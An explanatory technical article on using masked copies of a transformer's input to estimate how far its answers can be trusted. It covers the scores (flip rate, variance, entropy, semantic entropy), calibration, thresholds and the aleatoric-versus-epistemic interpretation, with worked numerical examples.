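# Masking parts of a transformer's input to estimate how far its answer can be trusted

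## What is a masking test, and why might it reveal confidence?

A masking test estimates how far to trust a particular answer from a neural network when nobody knows whether the answer is right. The tester hides part of the input, runs the same network again and checks whether the answer has changed, then repeats this with other parts hidden. If the answer stays the same, the tester takes that as a sign that the model is confident and probably correct. The test needs no labelled examples or retraining, but it requires an extra run of the network for every altered copy of the input.

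These networks are transformers, the design behind almost all current language models and a large share of image models. Most are pretrained, meaning they have learned from a large body of general data before anyone adapts them to a specific task.

### How a transformer reads, with and without gaps

Before a transformer processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which is built around self-attention, an operation that some earlier networks had already used. Self-attention recomputes the vector at each position as a weighted sum of information from the positions in the sequence, with larger weights where the contents match better. This sum ignores word order, so transformers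 add information about position to each vector. After several such layers, the vector for "film" in a review can contain information about an adjective two words earlier.

Some transformers, called encoders, let every position use information from every other position. Decoders, which generate text from left to right, let each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. Engineers also call this restriction masking, but it is a fixed part of the architecture, separate from the test.

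Transformers can process images with only a small change to the input. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into square patches and fed them in sequence to a standard transformer, as if each patch were a word. A 224 by 224 pixel picture, cut into 16-pixel squares, becomes a sequence of 196 patches.

Many encoders have already seen inputs with gaps, because they were pretrained to fill them. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a text encoder of the same name by choosing 15% of the tokens at random and training the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special placeholder, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% unchanged, so a passage of 100 tokens would contain about 12 placeholders. They used this mixture to soften a mismatch between pretraining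 and fine-tuning, the later stage in which the network trains on a specific labelled task and the placeholder never appears. A masking test brings the placeholder back after fine-tuning.

For images, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid far more in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. They removed 75% of the patches, passed only the visible quarter through the encoder, and had a small second network rebuild the missing pixels. They attribute the difference to language being dense with information and images being repetitive, which often lets a network fill in a missing patch from its neighbours without recognising any object. An image classifier that keeps its answer after losing a tenth of the patches has therefore passed a much easier test than a text classifier that keeps its answer after losing a tenth of the words.

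Encoders of this kind are still widely used for search and for filtering training data, and designers are still changing how much of the text they mask in pretraining. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, found that light masking produces better classifiers and heavy masking better search models, and they trained a single encoder on a mixture of texts with 5% and 50% of the tokens hidden. Decoder-only language models usually aren't trained with masking. To train one this way, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) first had to add a mask token to the model's vocabulary and remove the left-to-right restriction. A tester who wants to hide words from an ordinary decoder has to delete or replace them, and the model may never have learned how to interpret such gaps.

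### The test itself

*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) uses the film review "an artful intelligent film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre" to illustrate different kinds of damage to text. Suppose a fine-tuned encoder labels reviews as positive or negative, and it labels this one positive.

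The tester records that answer and then makes masked copies. One copy might hide "that", "the" and "genre". Another might hide "artful", "intelligent" and "well-established", which leaves

> an ___ ___ film that stays within the confines of a ___ genre

The tester runs the unchanged model on each copy and compares the new label with the recorded one. The test never uses the correct label. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this procedure to detect text that an attacker has doctored. It keeps the trained model fixed, randomly replaces tokens with a special token, each with a set probability, and measures how much probability the model still gives its original answer. Most of its tasks use 100 masked copies per input.

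One copy of the review is more informative than the other. Hiding "that", "the" and "genre" leaves the praise intact, so a model that switched to negative would look erratic. When both compliments are hidden, the remaining words describe a film that keeps within limits, which could pass for a mild complaint, and negative may be a good reading of them. Because one switch proves little, testers look at the pattern over many copies and condense it into a stability score.

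Masking may also change a model's output because the altered text is strange, and not only because evidence is missing. When Marjanović and colleagues compared seven ways of altering text, from typing errors to synonyms, replacing words with special tokens, particularly the mask token, usually hurt performance most.

### Stability, probability, calibration and correctness

People use the word "confidence" for several things here, and most of the confusion about masking tests comes from running them together.

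Stability is how consistently a model gives the same answer when its input changes. Anyone can measure it by running the model on many altered versions of an input, without knowing the correct answer.

The model's own probability comes from one run on the intact input. The network produces a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes and raw scores of 3 and 1, softmax gives the leading class 0.88. The usual confidence score is the largest of these numbers.

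Stability and probability carry some of the same information. In that example, the label flips only if the alteration closes the gap of 2 between the two raw scores. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that, in general, a flip can happen only if the gap between the top two scores is at most √2 times the size of the shift that the alteration causes in the scores. The gap is already known from the intact run, so a stability measurement can add information only through the shift, when altering some inputs moves their scores more than their probabilities suggest.

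Calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions. Under the standard interpretation, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The paper's main summary number, the expected calibration error, is the average difference between average confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If 60 predictions average 0.9 confidence and 48 are right, the difference for that group is 0.1. If the other 40 average 0.6 and 24 are right, the difference is 0, and the error for the whole set is 0.06. Large networks can do well on this measure; *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some families of image models that were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

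A stability score can be read as the probability that an answer is right only after someone has used labelled data to establish how the two correspond. If 90% of the masked copies keep the original label, such answers may not be right 90% of the time. Any correspondence found would hold only for the model, kind of input and way of masking tested.

Correctness, finally, is agreement with the truth. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) illustrate how it differs from stability in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* They redraw the same chart in different styles, ask a model the same question about each version, and plot the answers as bars. The height of the tallest bar shows how much the answers agree, while correctness depends on whether that bar represents the right answer. A model's most common answer can therefore be right even when its answers vary, or wrong even when they all agree. *When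 Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports many cases in which a model gave the same wrong answer to every altered version of a question.

### The hypothesis that connects them

Stability is not the same as correctness, and the usual reason for expecting one to track the other is an intuition about evidence. A well-supported answer depends on several parts of the input, so it should stay the same when some of them are removed. A guess, or an answer that depends on one accidental detail, should change when that detail is removed. Kalita and Singh describe this intuition for images, where a prediction looks fragile if it changes when someone rotates the picture by two degrees and dependable if it never changes.

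Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, use a narrower form of the idea for models that answer questions about pictures. In their version, a sound answer should hold when irrelevant content is removed. They use an object detector to find the things the question mentions, crop the image to that region, and compare the model's answers before and after. In their example, a brightly coloured object in the background sways the answer to a question about the foreground. Removing the background might expose this mistake, but asking again would not, because the background would still be there and the model would keep making the same error.

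The narrow form is easier to defend. If the masked material really is irrelevant, no good answer should depend on it, so a change in the answer counts against the model. But a person or another model must first decide what is relevant. Random masking avoids that decision but needs a stronger assumption, that the evidence for correct answers is usually spread over the input. Often the evidence is concentrated in a few words. In "not worth the ticket", the word "not" makes the phrase negative, so a good classifier should change its answer when that word is masked.

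An answer can also survive masking and still be wrong. A broken classifier that labels every review positive would pass any masking test because its answer never changes. When an answer survives, the model didn't need the hidden parts to produce it, but it may have relied on the visible parts or ignored the input altogether. The hypothesis is therefore best read as the testable claim that, for a given model and task, stable answers are right more often on average than unstable ones.

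### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide a model's uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not, in principle, aleatoric uncertainty. In the film review, the uncertainty about "stays within the confines" is aleatoric, because the phrase could be praise or criticism and careful human readers might disagree about it. If the word "artful" had almost never appeared in the model's training data, its uncertainty about the word would be epistemic.

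This division does not always fit language tasks. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) notes that a model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may spread its probability over many good answers without lacking any knowledge. An ambiguous question is hard to classify for a different reason, because its uncertainty comes from the input but the user can remove it by clarifying. Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty a masking test measures. Yin and colleagues call their masking score data uncertainty, while Luo and colleagues present theirs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

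### Putting a score to use

The practical purpose of a confidence score is to help decide which answers to act on. *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) studies selective prediction, in which a classifier may abstain on examples where its confidence is low. Those examples might then go to a person, such as a radiologist if the example is a scan. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) covers the closely related task of using a transformer's uncertainty to identify its wrong answers.

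Suppose a model has answered five questions. The two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.6 and 0.3, and the three right ones have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Accuracy over all five is 60%. If the system answers only when uncertainty is below 0.5, it keeps four answers and gets three right, or 75%. A stricter limit of 0.35 keeps three answers, two of them right, and accuracy falls to 67%. Abstaining more often can lower accuracy when a right answer has a higher uncertainty score than a wrong one.

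AUROC measures the quality of that ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, with ties counting half. The five answers give six pairs of one wrong and one right. The wrong answer at 0.6 is higher than all three right ones, which gives 3 points. The wrong answer at 0.3 is higher than one, tied with one and lower than one, which gives 1.5. The AUROC is therefore 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect separation. Ties matter in masking tests because a score that only counts agreements can take few distinct values, at most nine with eight copies.

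Good calibration does not guarantee a good AUROC. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. Conversely, halving every uncertainty score in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.75 but make the scores unusable as probabilities.

AUROC can also show whether stability adds anything to the model's own probability. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps between their top two scores and found that the size of the shift under mild distortions predicted errors on clean data with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. They used alterations such as blur, rotation and compression, so the result may not hold for masking. But it does mean that a masking score must predict errors better than the model's probability on the unmasked input to justify the extra computation.

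### How masking differs from its neighbours

Several other methods also measure disagreement across repeated runs. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the input unchanged and switches off random internal units on each run. An ensemble gives the same input to several separately trained models. Repeated sampling asks one model the same question many times, and the wording of the replies varies by chance. Semantic entropy groups those replies by meaning before measuring their spread. Paraphrasing rewords the question while trying to keep all of its content. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to input masking because it uses random masks, but it applies them to attention heads, the parallel units that carry out self-attention inside the network.

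A masking test hides parts of the input while keeping the model fixed. In *Grounding Predictive Reliability through Masked Observability*, which covers models that predict numerical values, Gao, Sick and Götz-Hahn (2026) contrast this with dropout and ensembles, which vary the model while keeping the input fixed. They add that the resulting number depends on the masking policy, the rule for what to hide and how much. This also applies well beyond numerical prediction. A review classifier, for example, can be stable when random words are hidden but unstable when adjectives are, so neither result measures its stability in general.

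## How is a score computed from the masked copies?

Once a tester has settled on a masking policy, the test itself is a short procedure:

1. Run the model on the intact input x. Record its answer, y, and the probability it gives to y, if the model makes that available.
2. Use the policy to draw N masked copies, x₁ to x_N.
3. Run the same model on every copy, with any randomness inside the model switched off. Record each new answer and the probability that the model still gives to y.
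4. Combine the N results into one score.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, and either accept the answer or send it for checking.

The policy and N have to stay the same for every input, since changing either changes the scores. The extra runs need not be slow, because a computer can usually process many copies at once.

### Five scores

The simplest score is the flip rate, the share of masked copies on which the answer differs from y. It uses only the answers, so it misses any change in probability that doesn't flip the answer. In a two-class task, for example, a copy that lowers the probability of y from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as unchanged.

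The average loss of probability keeps that information. If p_y(xᵢ) is the probability of the original answer on copy i, then

> average loss = (1/N) Σ (1 − p_y(xᵢ))

Yin and colleagues use this formula for their masking score. The word "loss" is slightly misleading, because the formula measures how far the probability falls short of 1, and the probability may have been well below 1 before any masking. If the model gave y a probability of 0.55 on the intact input and masking changes nothing, the average loss is still 0.45. To isolate the effect of masking, a tester can subtract the shortfall on the intact input, 1 − p_y(x).

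Variance measures how much the probability moves from copy to copy. With m as the mean of the N probabilities,

> variance = (1/N) Σ (p_y(xᵢ) − m)²

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical reason to look at the variance. They consider a smooth model with a single numerical output and make small random changes to its input in directions that keep the correct output constant. They prove that the variance of the model's output, divided by the variance of the changes, is approximately |g|² sin²θ, where g is the model's gradient (the direction and rate of its steepest increase) and θ is the angle between g and the gradient of the correct function. A high variance therefore means that the model responds to changes that should make no difference.

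The proof requires alterations that leave the right answer unchanged, but masking the "not" in "not worth the ticket" changes it. Low variance is also weaker evidence than high variance. A model whose output was always too large by the same amount would have the correct gradient everywhere, so its variance would be close to zero even though every output would be wrong.

Entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes, and measures how evenly they are spread. For a prediction q that gives class c the probability q(c),

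> H(q) = −Σ q(c) log q(c)

To score a masking test, the tester averages the N predictions class by class and takes the entropy of that average, H(q̄). Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has an equal share. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693.

This number can be high for two quite different reasons. The model may be undecided on every copy, or it may be confident on every copy but give conflicting answers. Mutual information picks out the conflict by subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions:

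> mutual information = H(q̄) − (1/N) Σ H(qᵢ)

The same quantity is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each copy's prediction and the average prediction. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* computes the quantity from 40 runs with different attention heads masked. Because a language model's vocabulary can exceed 150,000 tokens, the paper reduces the computation by keeping the 64 most likely tokens from each run and putting the remaining probability into one extra category.

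### A worked example

Suppose a two-class model has labelled three film reviews, and the tester makes five masked copies of each. These are the probabilities that the model gives to its original answer:

- Input A: 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.90, 0.94
- Input B: 0.94, 0.35, 0.91, 0.40, 0.88
- Input C: 0.55, 0.54, 0.56, 0.55, 0.55

For B, two of the five probabilities are below 0.5, so the flip rate is 0.4. The shortfalls are 0.06, 0.65, 0.09, 0.60 and 0.12, and their average is 0.304. The averaged prediction has probabilities of 0.696 and 0.304, and its entropy is 0.614. The five separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.443, so the mutual information is 0.614 − 0.443 = 0.171.

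| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average loss | 0.064 | 0.304 | 0.450 |
| Variance | 0.0004 | 0.0693 | 0.00004 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.238 | 0.614 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | 0.003 | 0.171 | 0.0001 |

The scores rank C differently. Variance and mutual information rank it as the most stable of the three inputs, even though the model's top answer is only slightly more probable than the next one. Average loss and entropy rank it as the most uncertain. The flip rate is the same for C and A.

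If the purpose is to find wrong answers, C deserves suspicion, because a well-calibrated model is wrong on 45% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.55. A tester who relies on variance or mutual information should therefore also check the model's ordinary probability. Average loss already includes that probability, so a good result for average loss may come mostly from confidence that was visible on the intact input, with little added by the masked copies.

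The scores also differ in whether they compare the copies with the original answer. Suppose all five copies of another input gave the original answer a probability of 0.05. The flip rate would be 1 and the average loss 0.95, but variance and mutual information would both be zero, because the copies agree perfectly with one another even though they disagree with the intact run. This can happen when every copy hides something essential, and a tester who computed only a measure of spread would miss the change.

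### How many copies are enough?

The masked copies are a random sample of the many ways to hide parts of an input, so a second set would give a somewhat different score. If the N copies are independent and the flip rate is f, its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(f(1 − f)/N). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies. For a flip rate of 0.4, the standard error is 0.22 with 5 copies and 0.05 with 100. If B's true flip rate is 0.4, a new set of five copies would show either one flip or three about half the time.

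Average loss is steadier because it uses the probabilities themselves. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the N probabilities divided by √N, or about 0.13 for B with five copies.

When no copies flip, the formula gives the flip rate an error of zero, which is too low. An input with a true flip rate of 0.2 still has a one in three chance of showing no flips in five copies. Similarly, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually far too narrow for small benchmarks. They recommend alternatives, including Bayesian methods, which start from a range of possible rates and update it with the data. If every flip rate is equally plausible beforehand, five copies without a flip leave a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.39. With 100 copies and no flips, the limit drops to 0.03.

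Variance has a further problem, which is that a small sample makes it too low on average. The formula measures distances from the mean of the same N values, and those values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the true variance is σ², the shortfall equals the variance of the sample mean, σ²/N. The expected result is therefore

> σ² − σ²/N = σ² (N − 1)/N

On average, the computed variance is 80% of the true variance with five copies and 99% with 100. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N removes the bias and raises B's variance from 0.0693 to 0.0866. Mutual information and the entropy of the averaged prediction also tend to be too low with few copies, for a similar reason.

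When every input has the same number of copies, the bias in the variance multiplies every score by the same expected factor, so it has little effect on the ranking or the AUROC. The bias matters when someone sets a threshold using 5 copies and later switches to 100, because the variance scores would rise by about 24% on average even with the same model and data.

### When the answer is free text

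A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so its answers are easy to compare. A language model might answer "Paris" on the intact input and "It's Paris" on a masked copy, and a literal comparison would count that as a flip. Light cleanup is enough to match numbers and multiple-choice letters. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) extract the final answer from each reply and treat 26 and 26.00 as the same.

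Sentences need a comparison of meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question. They use a second language model to judge this. Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the groups:

> semantic entropy = −Σ P(g) log P(g)

where P(g) is the probability that an answer belongs to group g. They estimate it by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group, or more simply by counting what share of the answers falls into the group. The two versions performed similarly.

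To compute semantic entropy, a model answers the same unmasked question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. This entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treated different wordings as different answers. Errors in the grouping can make a consistent answer look uncertain. When one model was asked when a satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the second model put these answers in separate groups.

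Ten answers are also too few to measure entropy accurately. The sample will miss some meanings that the model produces only occasionally, so the estimate is too low on average. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The method uses the number of groups that contain only one answer. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, two answers are alone in their groups, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

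An existing correction, the Chao-Shen estimator, shrinks each group's share by this factor and gives extra weight to groups that a small sample could easily miss. In the example, it raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42. McCabe and colleagues' variant more than halved the mean squared error on biomedical questions for all five models they tested. They used an estimate from 100 answers as the true value. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another estimator for samples of this size.

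A tester can apply semantic entropy to a masking test by generating an answer for each masked copy and grouping the answers by meaning. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers would differ even without masking. Song and colleagues allow for this by running each altered question several times. A tester can also run the intact question several times to see how much the answers vary without masking.

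Another option is to compare the distribution of answers before masking, P, with the distribution after masking, Q:

> divergence = Σ Q(g) log (Q(g)/P(g))

Suppose a model answers a question about a car's colour 16 times before masking and 16 times after. It gives "red" 15 times and "blue" once before masking, then "blue" 15 times and "red" once afterwards. The semantic entropy is 0.23 both times, which suggests a confident model. The divergence is 2.37, because masking changed the model's usual answer from "red" to "blue".

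Luo and colleagues use this divergence to compare answers about a whole image with answers about a cropped one. The divergence becomes infinite if a meaning appears only after masking, since P(g) is then zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, and never exceeds 0.693. Luo and colleagues also tried the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the reversed formula and a squared distance. The choice made little difference, though the formula above did best.

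A tester can also score the original answer instead of generating new ones. The model receives the masked input followed by its original answer, and the tester reads off the probability of each token in that answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which can go into the average loss or the variance. Because long answers have very small products, Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities when comparing answers of different lengths. They describe this as useful in practice but with little theory behind it.

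### What the tester needs to see

The flip rate and the counting version of semantic entropy need only the model's answers. The divergence can also use counts. Average loss, variance and mutual information need probabilities, at least in the forms given above.

Someone who has only the answers can still use those formulas by treating each answer as certain, but the resulting scores carry much less information. Average loss becomes the flip rate, and mutual information becomes the entropy of the answer shares, because each prediction has an entropy of zero. Input C would get the same scores as input A, because five unchanged answers don't show that the model was nearly undecided. Arana and colleagues note that with five answers per question, most of the useful information is in whether all five agree.

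A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read every token's probability. Commercial services often reveal less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, reports a 2025 survey of OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models. Of the 710 reachable endpoints, 23% returned token probabilities when asked, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If the original answer is not among them, the tester knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown.

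According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never provided token probabilities and Google provides the top 20. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not offer.

The same restriction applies to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Without access to it, a tester cannot reduce the randomness, and some flips will not be caused by masking. Chauvin and colleagues found that even token probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other people's. This variation alone could produce a variance as small as input A's. To account for this, a tester can run the intact input several times and see how large the score is when nothing is masked.

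### From a score to a decision

To turn a flip rate into a chance of being right, the tester needs held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training the model. The tester computes the score for each example and checks which answers were right. Suppose 500 held-out reviews give these results, with five masked copies per review:

| Flip rate | Reviews | Right answers | Accuracy |
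|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 279 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| 0.4 or more | 80 | 44 | 55% |

With a threshold of 0, the system answers only when no copy flips. It answers 60% of the reviews and gets 93% of those right. With a threshold of 0.2, it answers 84% and gets 89% of those right. If the application needs 90% accuracy, the tester has to choose 0. Because the tester chose the threshold using these 500 reviews, a second labelled set gives a fairer estimate of the accuracy to expect.

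Some applications need a different target. To detect doctored text, Yin and colleagues set the threshold so that their detector wrongly flags at most 10% of undoctored inputs. Choosing the threshold this way requires undoctored examples but not their correct labels.

The accuracy column can also serve as a simple probability map: a new review with a flip rate of 0.2 gets an 80% chance of being right. For a score that varies continuously, such as average loss, testers often fit a smooth curve instead. A common choice is the logistic function,

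> P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b × score)))

with a and b fitted to the held-out data. If the fit gave a = 3 and b = 6, the average losses of inputs A, B and C would become probabilities of 0.93, 0.76 and 0.57.

If the model's raw class scores are available, the tester can also use temperature scaling, which divides them by a constant fitted on held-out data before applying softmax. With the earlier raw scores of 3 and 1, dividing by 2 lowers the leading probability from 0.88 to 0.73 without changing the answer. *UAT-LITE* (2026) applies temperature scaling to raw scores averaged over repeated runs with dropout. The same calculation would work for scores averaged over masked copies.

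All of these maps can fail when the inputs change. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a detector that had learned from labelled examples to predict a language model's errors from its internal state. It performed worse on questions from a different dataset.

The model can change too, sometimes without notice. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed. A threshold fitted before such a change may no longer give the same accuracy. Testers can track the share of inputs whose scores exceed the threshold without labelling anything, and a sudden rise or fall is a good reason to label a fresh sample and refit the threshold. Occasional labelling is still necessary when the share is steady, because accuracy can fall while the scores stay the same.

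## What kind of uncertainty does the spread measure?

A model's answers may vary across masked copies of an input because the input is ambiguous, because the model has failed to learn something, or because the mask removed information that any reader would need. In the last case, there may be no fault to correct in the model or the original input.

### What each interpretation assumes

The most explicit case for calling this kind of variation aleatoric comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*. They used convolutional networks, an older design for images, to outline fetal brains and brain tumours in MRI scans. They treat each scan as one of many that the scanner could have produced of the same patient:

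> X = T(X₀) + e

Here X is the scan, X₀ the underlying image, T a transformation such as a rotation or a flip, and e random noise. T and e are unknown for any particular scan, so Wang and colleagues draw plausible values, undo their effect and run the same network on the result. For example, a fetus can lie in any direction, so they draw the rotation uniformly from the full circle. They use the entropy of the answers to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and separate runs with dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

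Their interpretation assumes that the altered copies are scans that could really have occurred, and that the correct outline changes only by moving with the image. Random word masking doesn't fit the first assumption well, because people don't write reviews with a tenth of the words blank. Masking would fit better where data really do go missing, such as when an electrode comes loose from a patient.

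Even for rotation, the label is debatable. A perfect network would outline a brain the same way at every angle, so any variation caused by rotation alone points to something the network has not learned. Noise is different because a noisy scan could have come from any of several clean images with different correct outlines.

Yin and colleagues name the uncertainty after whatever they vary, so they call the spread from masking the input "data uncertainty" and the spread from dropout "model uncertainty". Luo and colleagues call their measure epistemic because they assume that their crop keeps all the relevant evidence and that relevant and irrelevant content contribute separately to the answer. Under those assumptions, any ambiguity in the relevant part cancels out of the comparison. With random masking it may not cancel, because relevant evidence is removed too.

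### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates the uncertainty within each masked copy from the variation between copies. Suppose a model predicts a hidden number Y. The masking policy draws a mask M, and the model's prediction has mean μ(M) and variance v(M).

For a given mask, the average of Y² is v(M) + μ(M)². Averaging over all masks gives E[v(M)] + E[μ(M)²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, (E[μ(M)])², leaves

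> total variance = E[v(M)] + Var[μ(M)]

The term E[v(M)] is the average variance within a copy, or the uncertainty that remains when the model is given a particular copy. The term Var[μ(M)] is the variance of the mean across copies, which is the spread that a masking test measures.

The same split works for a classifier if we count the original answer as 1 and any other answer as 0. Input B from the earlier example had an average probability of 0.696, so its total variance is 0.696 × 0.304, or 0.212. Of this, 0.142 lies within copies and 0.069 between them. Input C had a probability of about 0.55 on every copy, so almost all of its variance lies within copies. Entropy can be split in the same way, with mutual information as the part between copies.

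The equation holds for any model and any policy, however poor, so it can't determine which part is aleatoric and which is epistemic. The spread depends on the policy because Var[μ(M)] is a variance over masks and the policy sets how often each mask occurs.

For example, a hidden number might be equally likely to be 0 or 10, with a single clue in the input revealing that it is 10. A good model predicts 10 with no variance when the clue is visible, and 5 with a variance of 25 when it is hidden. If the policy hides the clue in a share h of the copies, the average variance within copies is 25h and the variance between their predictions is 25h(1 − h).

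| Share of copies without the clue | Variance within copies | Variance between copies | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 2.25 | 24.75 |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The model, the input and the number are the same in every row, but hiding the clue half the time produces almost three times the spread of hiding it a tenth of the time.

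### Two opposite causes of zero spread

The spread is zero at both ends of the table. The model can always determine the answer when every copy contains the clue, and it always makes the same uninformed prediction when none does. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, for the best possible predictor, the spread is zero exactly when changing the visible parts never changes the predicted mean. This happens when every copy determines the answer and also when no copy contains any information about it.

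A review that repeats its praise in every sentence may therefore get the same stability score as a review in a language the model has never learned. The variance within copies can distinguish the two cases (it is 0 in the first row of the table and 25 in the last), but only if the model estimates its own variance well. The ordinary probability is the corresponding check for a classifier.

The same proposition helps with the question of names. It splits a trained model's spread into three parts:

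> spread = spread of the best predictor + variance of the model's errors + 2 × covariance of the two

The errors here are the differences between the model's predictions and the best possible ones. With enough training data they shrink towards zero, but the spread of the best predictor remains. In the clue example, that spread would still be 6.25 for a policy that hides the clue half the time. Epistemic uncertainty should disappear with enough data, so the spread under random masking can't be purely epistemic. It also isn't aleatoric uncertainty about the intact input, because in this example the intact input determines the number.

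The spread measures how much the prediction depends on the evidence that the masking policy varies. An imperfect model adds its own epistemic errors, which can make the spread too large or too small. For example, a poorly trained model that falls back on average predictions responds too little to its context, so its spread can be too small.

### Testing the distinction against a known answer

Gao and colleagues tested whether this dependence on context differs from model uncertainty. They started from a problem with evidential regression, in which a network outputs one number for noise in the data and another for its uncertainty about the mean. They proved that fitting such a network determines the total variance but not how it is divided between these two parts, because every ratio between them fits the data equally well. Their method, MORSE, uses masking to supply the information needed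 to separate them.

During training, MORSE makes four copies of a sequence and hides the same quarter of the positions in all of them. It then hides different further positions in each copy, so that half of every copy is missing. A small transformer predicts the values hidden in all four copies, once from each copy's remaining context. MORSE divides the variance of these four predictions by the transformer's estimate of the noise variance, and trains a separate output to predict this ratio. If the ratio is a quarter, the varying context is about as informative as four noisy measurements of the hidden value. After training, the network can estimate the ratio in a single run.

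To check the score, Gao and colleagues needed data with a known correct spread. They generated curves of 128 points from a Gaussian process, a random process in which a fixed rule determines how strongly nearby points are related. Given that rule and the noise level, a formula gives the best possible prediction of a hidden point from any set of visible ones.

They computed two reference values for each hidden point. The contextual reference is the variance of the best predictions across 128 masks. The training-set reference is the variance across 20 models, each trained on different data and tested with the same masks. Errors are average differences between the logarithms of the estimated and reference variances, so lower is better:

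| Method | Error against contextual variation | Error against training-set variation |
|---|---|---|
| MORSE | 0.774 | 1.499 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.807 | 1.185 |
| Monte Carlo dropout without attention dropout | 1.012 | 0.732 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.607 | 0.548 |

The bootstrap ensemble consists of five models, each trained on a random resample of the same data. An error of 0.774 means the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2, and an error of 1.607 by a factor of about 5. MORSE is closest to the contextual reference, while the ensemble is closest to the training-set reference. The same reversal appeared in all nine versions of the benchmark, which varied in curve smoothness and noise pattern.

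Monte Carlo dropout falls between the two references here, although researchers usually treat it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its attention dropout randomly cuts links that carry information between positions, so it hides context much as a mask does. When Gao and colleagues retrained the networks without attention dropout, the method moved away from the contextual reference and towards the training-set reference in all nine versions. A dropout score in a transformer can therefore partly measure dependence on context, even though the input never changes.

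MORSE's advantage over dropout was more in the size of its estimates than in their order. In five of the nine versions, dropout ranked the hidden points by contextual variance better than MORSE did. A lower error in this table therefore does not imply a better AUROC for finding wrong answers.

MORSE also understates how much contextual variance differs between points. Its estimates were about five times too high for the tenth of points with the least variance and too low by a factor of 2.4 for the tenth with the most. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the best predictions across masks contained only 82%.

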